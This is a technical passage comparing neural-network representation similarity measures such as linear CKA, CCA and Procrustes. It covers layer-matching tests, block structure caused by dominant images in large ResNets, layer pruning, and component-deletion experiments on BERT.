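Suppose a layer of 64 neurons has ten components that are the same in both networks and 54 that are unrelated, and each of the ten has ten times the variance of each of the 54. Mean squared CCA is then 10/64, or 0.16, while linear CKA is 1000/1054, or 0.95. SVCCA barely raises the CCA score, because keeping 99% of the variance removes only one of the 54 unrelated components. Kornblith and colleagues tried other thresholds on real networks, but none revealed the order of the layers.

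HSIC uses the same eigenvalues as CKA but matched only 22.2% of the layers correctly. It lacks CKA's normalisation, so a layer can score higher than the correct match just because its activations are large.

Kornblith and colleagues also examined directly which components two of the networks shared. They took each component uᵢ of a layer X in the first network and multiplied it by YYᵀ, the Gram matrix of the same layer in the second. The first network's Gram matrix, XXᵀ, scales uᵢ by its eigenvalue λᵢ without changing its direction. If the second network represents uᵢ in the same way, YYᵀ should do nearly the same. It did so only for the largest components, which were far fewer than the neurons in the layer. In the last pooled layer, which averages each feature over the whole image and has 64 neurons, about ten components agreed.

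CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the shared components of that layer probably separate the classes. A layer that gave all images of a class identical activations would have at most nine components after centring. Networks can also be similar in how they represent images within a class. When Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately for each class, using networks of a similar design, the average was close to the score for all images together. Each within-class score is normalised by the variance inside that class, so it can be high even if little of the total variance lies there.

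Small components are probably not the only reason CCA failed. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in the image, and if each filter's output at each position counts as a separate neuron, the first layers of these networks have 16,384 neurons. Kornblith and colleagues computed the scores on the 50,000 training images. Even 16,384 neurons with random activations would span a space containing about a third (16,384/50,000) of the squared length of any pattern over the images. The widest layers would therefore have a substantial mean squared CCA with every layer, related or not, and the same few layers would tend to score highest in every comparison. The 1.4% accuracy for the mean correlation also suggests a systematic error, since guessing would do far better.

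### The same test on Transformers

An experiment in the appendix of the 2019 paper removed the differences in layer width. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformer networks to translate English into German. They compared the encoders, the parts that read the English text, on 75,804 words and word pieces from 3,000 sentences. Each encoder has 12 sublayers of equal width, which alternate between self-attention (combining information from different words) and feed-forward processing (treating each word separately).

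Each sublayer normalises its input, rescales each neuron separately, applies attention or feed-forward processing, and adds the result to the original input. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test after each of these steps. Guessing would match about 8% of the sublayers.

| Measure | Normalising | Rescaling | Attention or feed-forward | Adding to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
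| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| CCA, mean squared | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Linear regression | 78.1% | 83.7% | 76.0% | 36.9% |

All the measures did much better than guessing, and linear CKA beat mean squared CCA at only one of the four points. The claim that CCA cannot match layers therefore holds for the convolutional networks but not in general.

Linear CKA did better in only one respect. Rescaling the neurons raised its accuracy from 78.6% to 95.6%, but does not affect CCA. After the rescaling, CKA was also higher between sublayers of the same type than between an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer. This pattern was consistent across seeds, which supports the view that the scale of different directions carries information.

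### Depth, width and training data

Kornblith and colleagues then used linear CKA to study the effect of depth. They repeated the layers of a ten-layer image network two, four or eight times. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.9% to 94.8% at 18 layers, then fell to 93.7% at 34 layers and 91.3% at 66. In the deepest network, more than half of the layers had a high CKA with the last layer, which suggested that those layers added little.

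To check this, they trained a linear probe on each layer's activations to classify the images. In the shallower networks, the probes became more accurate from layer to layer. In the 66-layer network, their accuracy stopped improving before the halfway point. This is stronger evidence than the CKA scores alone, because the probes directly measure whether the classes become easier to separate linearly.

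Kornblith and colleagues also compared shallower networks with deeper ones and found that the layers lined up in order, as if the extra layers had been inserted between the old ones. As networks got wider, CKA between networks trained from different seeds approached 1, and it did so at smaller widths in the early layers.

They also found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the similarity in the early layers came from training and not from the architecture alone.

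### What a correct match establishes

The layer-matching test uses only the order of the scores. A measure passes if it scores the corresponding layer 0.4 and all the others 0.3, so an accuracy of 99.3% does not imply that the corresponding layers are nearly the same.

The test also assumes that corresponding layers are the most similar. In *ReSi* (2024), Klabunde, Wald and colleagues cite the test as an example of "grounding by design", in which researchers construct groups of representations that ought to be alike and check whether a measure recovers them. They point out that this kind of evaluation is only as valid as the assumption behind the groups.

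Even if the assumption is correct, a measure can pass this test without detecting what the layers compute. Suppose the participation ratio fell steadily with depth, in the same way for every seed. We could then match every layer correctly from participation ratios alone, without comparing which images the layers represent as similar. Any other property that changes with depth and is stable across seeds would work too.

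Stability across seeds is also different from agreement in function. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained thousands of recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry an internal state forward. One task was to remember the last non-zero signal on each of three input channels. The networks had four architectures and two activation functions, and all of them performed the task well. In the main analysis, SVCCA similarity scores still grouped them by architecture and activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings.

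In some cases, a trained network was more similar to an untrained network of the same type than to a trained network of another type. This differs from what Kornblith and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, so the effect of architecture on the score seems to depend on the networks and the task. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much more agreement when they compared the networks' fixed points, the states a network stays in while its input is constant. On the memory task, networks of all types had developed much the same arrangement of fixed points, with a stable one for each of the eight combinations of signals to remember. Networks can therefore solve a task in the same way and still have clearly different geometry.

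*Contravariance Theory* proves that when the linear CKA between two layers is very close to 1, a linear map can accurately predict one layer's activations from the other's. A linear map may also predict well between layers whose CKA is low.

### Later benchmarks

*ReSi* is the broadest comparison of similarity measures so far, with 24 measures, six tests and 14 network architectures. Two tests use networks that differ only in their seeds, and check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their outputs for individual examples. Three tests check whether a measure can separate groups of networks that were trained differently. The groups differ in how many of the training labels are random, how reliably an artificial feature (a shortcut) predicts the label, or how strongly the training examples are altered. The sixth test checks whether the similarity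 between layers of a network falls as the layers get further apart.

Linear CKA performed unevenly across two networks. ResNet18 classified images, and BERT, a language network, classified sentences from film reviews.

| Test | ResNet18 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy (correlation) | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Difference in outputs (correlation) | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Random labels (separation) | 1.00 | 0.59 |
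| Shortcuts (separation) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Altered examples (separation) | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Distance between layers (correlation) | 0.87 | 0.96 |

A separation of 1.00 means that every pair of networks from the same group had a higher score than every pair from different groups. On ResNet18, CKA separated the groups almost perfectly but was only weakly related to differences in accuracy between seeds. Its correlation of 0.36 was still the highest of all 24 measures. These results suggest that success on tests like the one from 2019 is little evidence of how well a measure tracks function.

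Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language networks, eighth for vision networks and 11th for networks that process graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, for language. For vision they prefer Jaccard similarity, which measures how much each example's nearest neighbours overlap between the two representations.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well similarity measures distinguish families of networks, using 35 vision networks from six families, all trained on the same images. Each measure's separation score was the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the similarity scores. Linear CKA scored 3.91, almost the same as a form of RSA at 3.95. A Procrustes measure scored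 2.96, linear regression 2.09, PWCCA 1.55 and SVCCA 1.02.

It is not clear that a higher number is better. Wu, Saha and colleagues acknowledge in *Measuring the Measures* (2025), a shorter account of the same project, that the benchmark relies on human intuitions about which networks should be similar, and that networks from different families may converge. CCA and linear regression measure what a linear map can recover from a layer. If that information is much the same for most vision networks, these measures should show little separation between families.

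Two recent papers repeated the layer-matching test. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) used 1,024 images and small convolutional networks like those of 2019, with eight layers each. Linear CKA matched 94.4% of the layers, Procrustes 66.0% and CCA 12.5%. The Procrustes result fits the explanation by variance weights, because Procrustes favours large components less strongly than CKA does. CCA matched exactly one layer in eight, with no variation between networks. We would expect this if every layer had more neurons than there were images. CCA would then give every pair of layers the same score, and a rule that breaks ties by taking the first layer would be right one time in eight.

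The same paper tested whether measures could match recordings from the visual cortex of different mice. CKA matched a recording from one of six areas to one from the same area in another mouse 28.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A new measure, based on how sensitive the neurons are to small changes in the stimulus relative to their noise, was right 45.8% of the time. The two measures were about equally accurate at matching recordings by depth within a single area, at 48.3% for CKA and 46.6% for the new measure.

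Linear CKA did less well on the language networks GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compared five networks of each size, trained from different seeds. CKA matched 69% of the layers for GPT-2 small and 61% for GPT-2 medium. This was better than SVCCA (50% and 44%) and linear regression (16% and 7%), but a new measure reached 88% and 89%. The new measure stores a set of activations from which the other activations can be approximately rebuilt, labels each stored activation with the text it came from, and computes how much the labels of two networks overlap.

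These comparisons used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a Transformer adds its output. In the 2019 Transformer experiment, linear CKA had its lowest accuracy, 73.6%, on the residual stream. This may be because each layer changes only part of the running total. If a few large components pass through many layers almost unchanged, they will dominate the score for all of those layers, and the corresponding layer will score only slightly higher than its neighbours.

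## Blocks of similar layers in very wide and very deep networks

In very wide or very deep image networks, linear CKA can be close to 1 across hundreds of consecutive layers, largely because of a small group of images. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues named these long runs of similar layers "block structure" and traced them to a single principal component that the layers share. In a 2022 paper, they found that this component mostly separates a few images, often with the same background colour, from the others.

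The 2020 study used residual networks (ResNets), which consist of small groups of layers. Each group adds its output to its input. These groups are usually called residual blocks, but we will call them residual units to avoid confusion with block structure. Some networks had the standard width and 32 to 164 convolutional layers. Others had 14 to 38 convolutional layers and up to ten times the standard width. Nguyen and colleagues trained each design from ten seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They computed CKA between all pairs of layers within each network and plotted the scores as a heatmap, where bright cells mark similar layers. The heatmaps include every intermediate result, such as the values before and after each normalisation step, so they have many more rows than the network has convolutional layers.

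The heatmaps of small networks look like a checkerboard, because the outputs of residual units are more similar to each other than to the layers inside the units. In larger networks, a large bright square appears, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. This square is a block of similar layers. On CIFAR-10, for example, a ResNet of standard width has a block at depth 110 but not at depth 44. A ResNet of depth 38 has one at ten times the standard width but not at twice.

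Residual connections do not cause the blocks, since wide networks still developed them when Nguyen and colleagues removed the connections. (They could not repeat the experiment with very deep networks, which train poorly without residual connections.) The blocks also do not mean that training failed. Unlike the 66-layer network that Kornblith and colleagues trained, the large ResNets were slightly more accurate than the small ones, with 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 164 layers compared with 93.5% at 32.

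Whether blocks appear depends on the size of the network relative to its training data. Nguyen and colleagues kept the design fixed and trained on fewer images, with the same number from each class. Blocks then appeared in narrower and shallower networks, although the images used to compute CKA had not changed.

On ImageNet, the study compared the networks' predictions, not how their layers are related, so the evidence about blocks comes from networks trained on much smaller data sets. A ResNet-50 with a wider third stage and one with a deeper third stage both classified 78.0% of the images correctly. Their accuracy differed significantly on 419 of the 1,000 classes, though usually by very little. The wider version did better on buildings and landforms (74.9% against 74.6%), and the deeper version did better on consumer goods (72.4% against 72.1%).

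### A single shared component

When the first principal component dominates the spectrum of each of two layers, their CKA is close to the squared cosine between those two components. Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked for the cause of the blocks in the first components.

The first principal component explained most of the variance in layers inside a block, and much less in layers outside it. It also explained a clearly larger share in networks with a block than in networks without one, across ten designs with several seeds each.

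Layers that each have a dominant component form a block only if those components are similar. Nguyen and colleagues next computed the squared cosine between the first components of every pair of layers. The resulting heatmap resembled the CKA heatmap and had a bright square in the same place, so the first component is almost the same across the block's layers.

Finally, they removed the first component from every layer and computed CKA again, and the block almost disappeared. Removing the component replaces X with X − u₁u₁ᵀX, so the sums in both the numerator and the denominator of the decomposition start at the second component.

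For example, suppose the first component explains 90% of the variance in each of two layers, and ten other components explain 1% each. If the layers share the first component and the others are all uncorrelated, CKA is 8100/8110, or 0.999. If the layers share all eleven components, it is 1. These scores are nearly equal, but removing the first component lowers CKA to 0 in the first case and leaves it at 1 in the second.

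In networks without a block, by contrast, the first principal components explained little of the variance, the squared cosines between them did not resemble the CKA heatmap, and removing them left the heatmap mostly unchanged. This shows that removing the first component does not destroy similarity in general.

Removing one component may not be enough when several are large. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) examined chat versions of LLaMA-2, in which the first component stays nearly the same from layer to layer. But CKA dropped sharply at layers 4 and 12, and these drops followed changes in the second and third components. We would therefore remove components one at a time and check when the heatmap changes.

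The blocks also differ between seeds. In small ResNets, the heatmap that compares two seeds looks much like the heatmap of a single network. In large ones, every seed has a block, but its size and position vary. The layers in one network's block have low CKA with the layers in another's, while layers outside the blocks are fairly similar across seeds. Layers at the same relative depth are also similar between networks of different widths and depths, if neither network has a block.

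This limits the earlier finding by Kornblith and colleagues that networks from different seeds become more similar as they get wider. The two studies used different network designs, so their results do not contradict each other, but extra width does not make the layers of all networks converge. The result also puzzled Nguyen and colleagues, because the component persists through hundreds of layers, which suggests that it reflects something in the data, but it also changes with the seed, which suggests that it is an accident of training.

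### A few images with the same background

Projecting an image's activations onto a layer's first principal component gives a single value. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues plotted these values for the test images and found that they fall into two groups. Most are small, but some are orders of magnitude larger than the median. They called the images with the large values dominant datapoints.

The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 trained on CIFAR-10 and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed. Within each network, the same images were dominant at layers 250 and 500. Networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a collection of microscope scans of tissue, also had dominant images, which shared features such as large dark spots or a clear pink background. In networks without a block, the values formed a single group and the images with the largest values changed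 from layer to layer.

To test whether the dominant images cause the block, Nguyen and colleagues left out the images with the largest projections at layer 300 and recomputed the heatmaps for three ResNet-164 networks trained from different seeds. Leaving out 10% of the images eliminated the block in all three networks, and in one of them 1% was enough. The first component's share of the variance also fell substantially. The networks and their activations for the remaining images were unchanged.

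We can reproduce the effect with simple numbers. Suppose two layers process 10,000 images. In both layers, the same 100 images have an activation of 100 along one direction, and all other images have 0. Each layer also has 100 smaller components with a variance of 1, which are unrelated to the other layer's. The variance of the large component is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or 99. The numerator of CKA is then about 99² + 1 and the denominator is 99² + 100, which gives a score of 0.99, even though the two layers arrange 99% of the images in unrelated ways. Without the 100 images, the score is about 0.01.

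The large component explains only half of the variance in this example, but it accounts for 99% of the squared eigenvalues.

Dominant images also explain why the blocks of two seeds have a low CKA. Suppose that 1% of the images are dominant in each network, and that all dominant images in a network have the same value on its first component. If the two groups have no image in common, the correlation between the two first components is about −0.01 and its square is 0.0001. Even if the groups share half of their images, the squared correlation is only about 0.25. The first component therefore reflects a real property of the images, but the property differs between seeds, which resolves the contradiction that puzzled Nguyen and colleagues.

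### Why colour matters

Dominant images produce unusually large activations throughout the block, and these activations point in similar directions. Both properties contribute to the images' influence because each entry of the Gram matrix is the product of two images' activation lengths and the cosine of the angle between the activations. If two images have activations 100 times as long as usual, their entry can be 10,000 times as large as an ordinary pair's.

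To test whether the background colour itself produces the large activations, Nguyen and colleagues filled each image with the colour of its top left pixel. The network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds responded even more strongly to plain blue images than to the originals, but only weakly to plain white ones. The network whose dominant images had white backgrounds showed the reverse pattern. Plain green images did not strongly activate either network. On Patch Camelyon, a plain pink image also produced larger activations than the scan its colour came from.

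This is good evidence that the large activations do not depend on the objects in the pictures. Randomly changing the colours of the training images, for example their brightness and hue, reduced the blocks in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The dark spots in the tissue scans show that colour is not the only possible cause.

Dominant images also affect other versions of CKA. Nguyen and colleagues tried a cosine kernel, which ignores the length of the activations, and RBF kernels with six bandwidths. Under the cosine kernel, dominant images are similar to one another and different from the rest. Under an RBF kernel, they are far from all other images, including other dominant ones, whose activations have different lengths. The linear kernel produced particularly strong blocks. Under every kernel, leaving out the dominant images eliminated any block that had appeared.

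The number of images that must be left out depends on the network. In a random batch of 128 images, 14 were dominant in a ResNet-38 ten times the standard width, but only two were in a ResNet-164. Leaving out a fixed 1% of the images could therefore miss most of the dominant ones in the wide network.

Whether a block appears depends on the images used to compute CKA as well as on the network. Nguyen and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed much the same blocks on distorted CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-100, but the heatmaps looked very different on tissue scans. A heatmap should therefore always come with a description of the images used to compute it.

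### How blocks develop and how to prevent them

Blocks form early in training. In a ResNet-110 that Nguyen and colleagues tracked, the first component began to explain most of the variance after about 30 training steps. Some structure was visible in the heatmap by the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training images), and its shape changed little after epoch 20 of 300.

The content of the block took much longer to settle. During the first half of training, the layers in the block had a low CKA with the same layers of the finished network, and the dominant images kept changing. In a ResNet-164, Nguyen and colleagues also followed one image that was dominant at the end of training. Its value on the first component fell sharply at epochs 120 and 240, when the network's layers were also unlike those of the finished network. Two heatmaps can therefore look almost the same while their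 components separate different images. To tell whether a network has stopped changing, we have to compare its layers directly with those of a later checkpoint.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on dominant first components. For each affected layer, they added the following term to the quantity that training minimises:

α × max(λ₁/‖X‖² − 0.2, 0)

Here X is the centred activation matrix for the current batch of training images, and λ₁/‖X‖² is the share of variance that the first component explains. The penalty is zero while this share is below 20%, a threshold they chose after looking at networks without blocks. They set the penalty's strength α to 0.1, 1 or 10. Computing a full singular value decomposition at every step would be slow, so they kept an estimate of the first component's direction in neuron space and refined it slightly with each batch.

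The penalty eliminated the blocks. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty than without it in all 14 combinations of design and training set, including these five.

| Training images | Network | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, width × 10 | 95.7% | 95.9% |
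| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-224 | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-38, width × 10 | 80.5% | 81.1% |

These results show that large networks do not need a block to classify images well. They are weaker evidence that blocks do harm, because the gains on the full CIFAR-10 data set are only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a change to training may affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to the block.

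Limiting the first component to 20% of the variance does not guarantee that no block will form, because that component can still largely determine the CKA score if many small components share the rest. The penalty worked in these networks, but anyone who uses it elsewhere should check the whole spectrum. A limit on λ₁²/Σλ² would control the first component's influence on CKA more directly.

Several ordinary training methods also reduced or eliminated the blocks. Shake-Shake regularisation, which combines parallel branches of a network in random proportions during training, eliminated them at every network size that Nguyen and colleagues examined. Starting from a network already trained on other data reduced them, and so did training on batches of 16 images instead of 128, though some of the largest networks still had visible blocks.

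The penalty, Shake-Shake and the use of already trained networks also made different seeds more similar. We would expect this if large networks share many smaller components and the dominant images hide the agreement. When the first component is large, a low CKA between two seeds is therefore as hard to interpret as a high CKA between two layers.

### What a bright block can mean

A bright block in a heatmap may mean only that its layers represent a few examples similarly. We can check this by plotting the first component's values across the examples, then recomputing CKA without that component and again without the examples that have the largest values. If the block remains, its layers also represent ordinary examples similarly.

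Blocks can have other causes. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) studied image networks whose early layers separate the classes and whose later layers, which they call the tunnel, mainly compress the result. In a plain network with 12 hidden layers, trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel layers had a high CKA with one another. In the tunnels of this network and of VGG-19, a convolutional network, the number of components with more than negligible variance fell to about ten, the number of classes.

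Such a block reflects the arrangement of whole classes, so it should remain when we remove the first component, whereas a block that depends on dominant images would disappear. Suppose two layers have the same nine equal components, the most that ten perfectly compressed classes can have, so that their CKA is 1. Because the components are equal, we may remove a different pattern from each layer. Each layer keeps eight of the nine shared dimensions, and CKA is still at least 7/8.

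Tunnels and blocks also respond differently to the amount of training data. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, a larger data set with the same number of classes, and the tunnel began at the seventh layer in both cases. Blocks appear in smaller networks when there is less data. The comparison is imperfect because CINIC-10 also contains different images, but it suggests that tunnels and blocks are at least partly distinct.

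*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) contains the most direct replication of the blocks that we have found. Islam, Liu and Sarkar found blocks in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, using CKA with an RBF kernel instead of a linear one. When they restricted the kernel to each image's nearest neighbours, the block became fainter in the later layers. It faded further with a new measure that also accounts for how near each neighbour is, and disappeared in the later layers. This fits the view that the block is produced by large distances between groups of images, not by agreement about which images are close together.

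In their replication, Islam and colleagues attribute the block in that network to dominant groups of images, as the 2022 paper did, but they did not test this by leaving any images out. They also found a block when they compared ten ResNet-18 networks trained from different seeds, which is hard to explain by dominant images that change with the seed. These smaller networks may instead share an arrangement of the classes, as the layers of a tunnel do, but checking this would require removing the first component.

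Nguyen and colleagues (2022) studied only large networks trained on fairly small image collections, and they call for further work on language networks and larger, more varied data. A few examples can dominate in other networks too. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), leaving out the first position of each text reduces the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but only from 92% to 88% in Pythia-160M, another language network.

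### Can the layers of a block be removed?

Before the discovery of dominant images, a simpler interpretation of the blocks was that the network has more layers than it needs and the layers in a block do little. Two experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in 2020 support this interpretation.

They first trained a linear probe on every layer. Probe accuracy rose throughout networks without a block, but in networks with one, it hardly improved inside the block. Comparing probes before and after each residual connection suggested that these connections preserved much of the information.

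They then deleted residual units one at a time, starting from the end of each stage, and kept the residual connections so that the signal could skip the missing layers. Deleting units from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block, but lowered it in networks without one. The size of the drop also varied between seeds and seemed to depend on how large and clear the block was.

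These results are compatible with the discovery of dominant images, but the high CKA does not explain the results. Accuracy and probes depend on all the images, whereas the CKA of a block depends mainly on the dominant ones. The block disappears when we remove the dominant component, so its layers must change how ordinary images are arranged. The probes suggest that these changes do little to separate the classes.

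The two findings could have a common cause. A network that is large for its training data may have more layers than it needs and may also be prone to dominant images. Clear blocks would then occur together with removable layers even if the similarity of the layers did not make them removable. Deleting layers from networks trained with the penalty could test this. If the layers were still removable without a block, the block would be only a sign of excess size.

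Removable layers can still be active. Nguyen and colleagues found that neurons in a block output zero about as often as neurons elsewhere in the network, so the block's layers still apply a nonlinear transformation to their input. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) similarly argues that high CKA between late layers shows that the layers have similar geometry, but not that any of them simply copies its input.

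Resetting a layer's weights to their initial values can have a very different effect from skipping the layer. Masarczyk and colleagues found that probes on the seventh of VGG-19's 19 layers reached 95% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The weights of the later layers changed relatively little during training, yet resetting them made the network much less accurate. An untrained layer transforms the signal in a way the rest of the network did not learn to handle, whereas a residual connection passes the signal on unchanged.

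The similar layers at the end of a network can also affect results on other data. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used probes to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. The last layer before the tunnel usually gave the best results, so removing the later layers would help for such uses.

Recent work on smaller networks confirms that late layers are often unnecessary, but it does not show that CKA is the best way to find them. Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, removed the last layers of image networks partway through training, added a simple new output layer and continued training. The shortened networks were about as accurate as the full ones. They chose where to cut by comparing the variance within classes to the variance between classes, without using CKA.

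*Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) used CKA to choose at each step whether to remove whole layers or individual filters from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. Until pruning was heavy, the accuracy was similar to that of networks pruned by random choices. Random choices started to reduce accuracy once they had eliminated 56% of the computation in ResNet-32 and 70% in ResNet-56, while the method based on CKA could remove more without this loss.

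In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) tested the connection more directly in seven language networks from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families. They removed two, three or four consecutive layers with either high or low CKA and measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts text better. These are three of their results from removing two layers.

| Network | Nothing removed | High-CKA layers removed | Low-CKA layers removed |
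|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 32.4 | 178.5 |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 88.9 | 901.9 |
| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 55.7 | 26.9 |

In the Pythia and OLMo networks, removing layers with high CKA did much less damage than removing layers with low CKA, but the damage was still considerable. In Amber-7B, removing the high-CKA layers did more damage than removing the low-CKA ones, whether Kim and Lim removed two, three or four layers. Across all possible groups of consecutive layers in that network, CKA was almost unrelated to the damage from removal, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.18.

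Even the success in Pythia may be partly due to the layers' positions. The layers with the lowest CKA were near the input in 13 of 15 comparisons, so CKA may partly have separated early layers from later ones. Similarity is also an incomplete guide because, according to Kim and Lim, a layer can leave most of the geometry unchanged and still contribute something that later layers depend on. CKA can suggest which layers to try removing first, but finding out whether the network needs them requires removing them and measuring its performance.

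## Changing single principal components in a language model and in neural recordings

Two layers of a trained network usually differ in many ways, so it is hard to say which difference lowered their CKA score. A cleaner test is to delete or alter chosen principal components of one representation and compare the result with the original. An exact formula gives the change in linear CKA after a deletion. In experiments on the language model BERT and on recordings from monkeys' brains, removing useful information often hardly changed the score.

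### How deletion changes the score

Let Y be X without some of its components. Each remaining component has the same pattern and the same eigenvalue in Y as in X. In the decomposition of CKA, it therefore has a squared cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with every other component, so the numerator is the sum of λ² over the components we kept. The denominator is √(total Σλ²) × √(kept Σλ²). Dividing gives

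CKA(X, Y) = √(kept Σλ² / total Σλ²)

The same argument applies to the normalised Bures similarity, which is related to Procrustes distance and sums singular values without squaring them. This similarity equals √(kept Σλ / total Σλ), the square root of the share of variance that remains.

If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i² (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), their squares add up to about 1.082, of which the first component contributes 1. Deleting that component leaves a CKA of √(0.082/1.082), or 0.28. Deleting everything after the tenth component removes about 6% of the variance but leaves CKA at 0.9999.

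| Components kept | Share of variance | CKA with the original | Normalised Bures similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All but the first | 39% | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| First only | 61% | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| First two | 76% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| First three | 83% | 0.997 | 0.91 |
| First ten | 94% | 0.9999 | 0.97 |

The last four rows also give the highest CKA with X that a representation with only k components can have, because the first k components give the best rank-k approximation of XXᵀ. A representation with a single component could score 0.96 against a layer with this spectrum.

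In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) made the first of these deletions on artificial data whose singular values fell as 100/i, so the spectrum was the same up to a constant factor. CKA dropped from 1.0 to 0.27, and further deletions also followed the rule closely.

| Largest components deleted | CKA measured by Raju | CKA from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
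| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The tiny differences may come from centring. Raju used random patterns, which do not sum exactly to zero, so centring changes them slightly.

Raju also added noise to the small components of another artificial data set, with 2,000 examples and 512 neurons. The first 34 components explained 90% of the variance. Weak noise in the other 478 left CKA above 0.999. The rule explains this, because deleting all 478 would lower CKA only to 0.9998. Stronger noise did change CKA, as we would expect once the noise gives those components large eigenvalues.

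### Deleting components from BERT

We cannot tell from the formula whether the deleted components mattered. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested this on BERT, a standard language model at the time, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to other changes (specificity).

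They used the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 768 neurons. They deleted principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on what remained to tell positive from negative sentences in SST-2, a collection of film reviews. They called a deletion detectable once the difference between the reduced layer and the original exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different seeds. The following results are for the last layer, where the probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion and guessing would give 50%.

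| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

In this layer, CKA did not detect the removal of components until only about 23 of the 768 remained. Ding and colleagues summarise the problem as CKA failing to detect changes outside the ten largest components.

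By the deletion rule, a deletion is detectable only when the remaining components hold less than s² of the total Σλ², where s is the CKA between the same layer in two seeds. If s is 0.9, the threshold is 81%. With eigenvalues of 1/i², the first component alone holds 92%, so we could delete all the others without detecting the change.

The order of the three measures also fits how heavily each one weights high-variance components. A component's influence grows with λ² in CKA and with λ in Procrustes distance. By our reading of the PWCCA formula, influence there grows roughly with √λ, because the weights add up absolute values instead of squares.

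Ding and colleagues then turned the test into a benchmark. They took ten BERT networks with different seeds and made 14 versions of a layer in each, deleting between 0 and 767 principal components. Of these 140 versions, the one with the most accurate probe served as the reference. For each measure, they correlated the versions' distances from the reference with their differences in probe accuracy. They repeated this for layers 8 to 12 and averaged the rank correlations, which were 0.870 for PWCCA, 0.860 for Procrustes and 0.751 for CKA. The gap between PWCCA and CKA was widest in the last layer, where PWCCA reached 0.955 and CKA 0.766. Mean squared CCA, which ignores variance, averaged about 0.754, so weighting components by variance gave CKA no advantage here.

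Within a single network, CKA and Procrustes would rank the 14 versions in the same order, since the difference measured by each grows with every further deletion. We think CKA did worse because 126 of the 140 versions have a different seed from the reference. A slight mismatch between two seeds' largest components can affect CKA more than deleting hundreds of small ones. Deleting small components that the reference doesn't share can even raise CKA a little, because it shrinks the denominator and hardly changes the numerator.

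### Where CKA did well, and where CCA failed

PWCCA has the opposite weakness. Ding and colleagues compared the layers of five pairs of BERT networks. PWCCA placed layer 7 of one network further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own network, so the seed had a larger effect than even large differences in depth. CKA did better and could separate layer 7 of the other network from layers 4 and 10 of the same one. Procrustes could do so only for layers four or five steps away.

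CKA therefore ranked first when the benchmark varied the layer and seed instead of deleting components. The table gives the rank correlations for all the language tests.

| What varied | Ability tested | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and seed | Probe on question answering (QNLI) | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Layer and seed | Probe on film reviews | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
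| Deleted components and seed | Probe on film reviews | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs (HANS) | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Both training seeds | Numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

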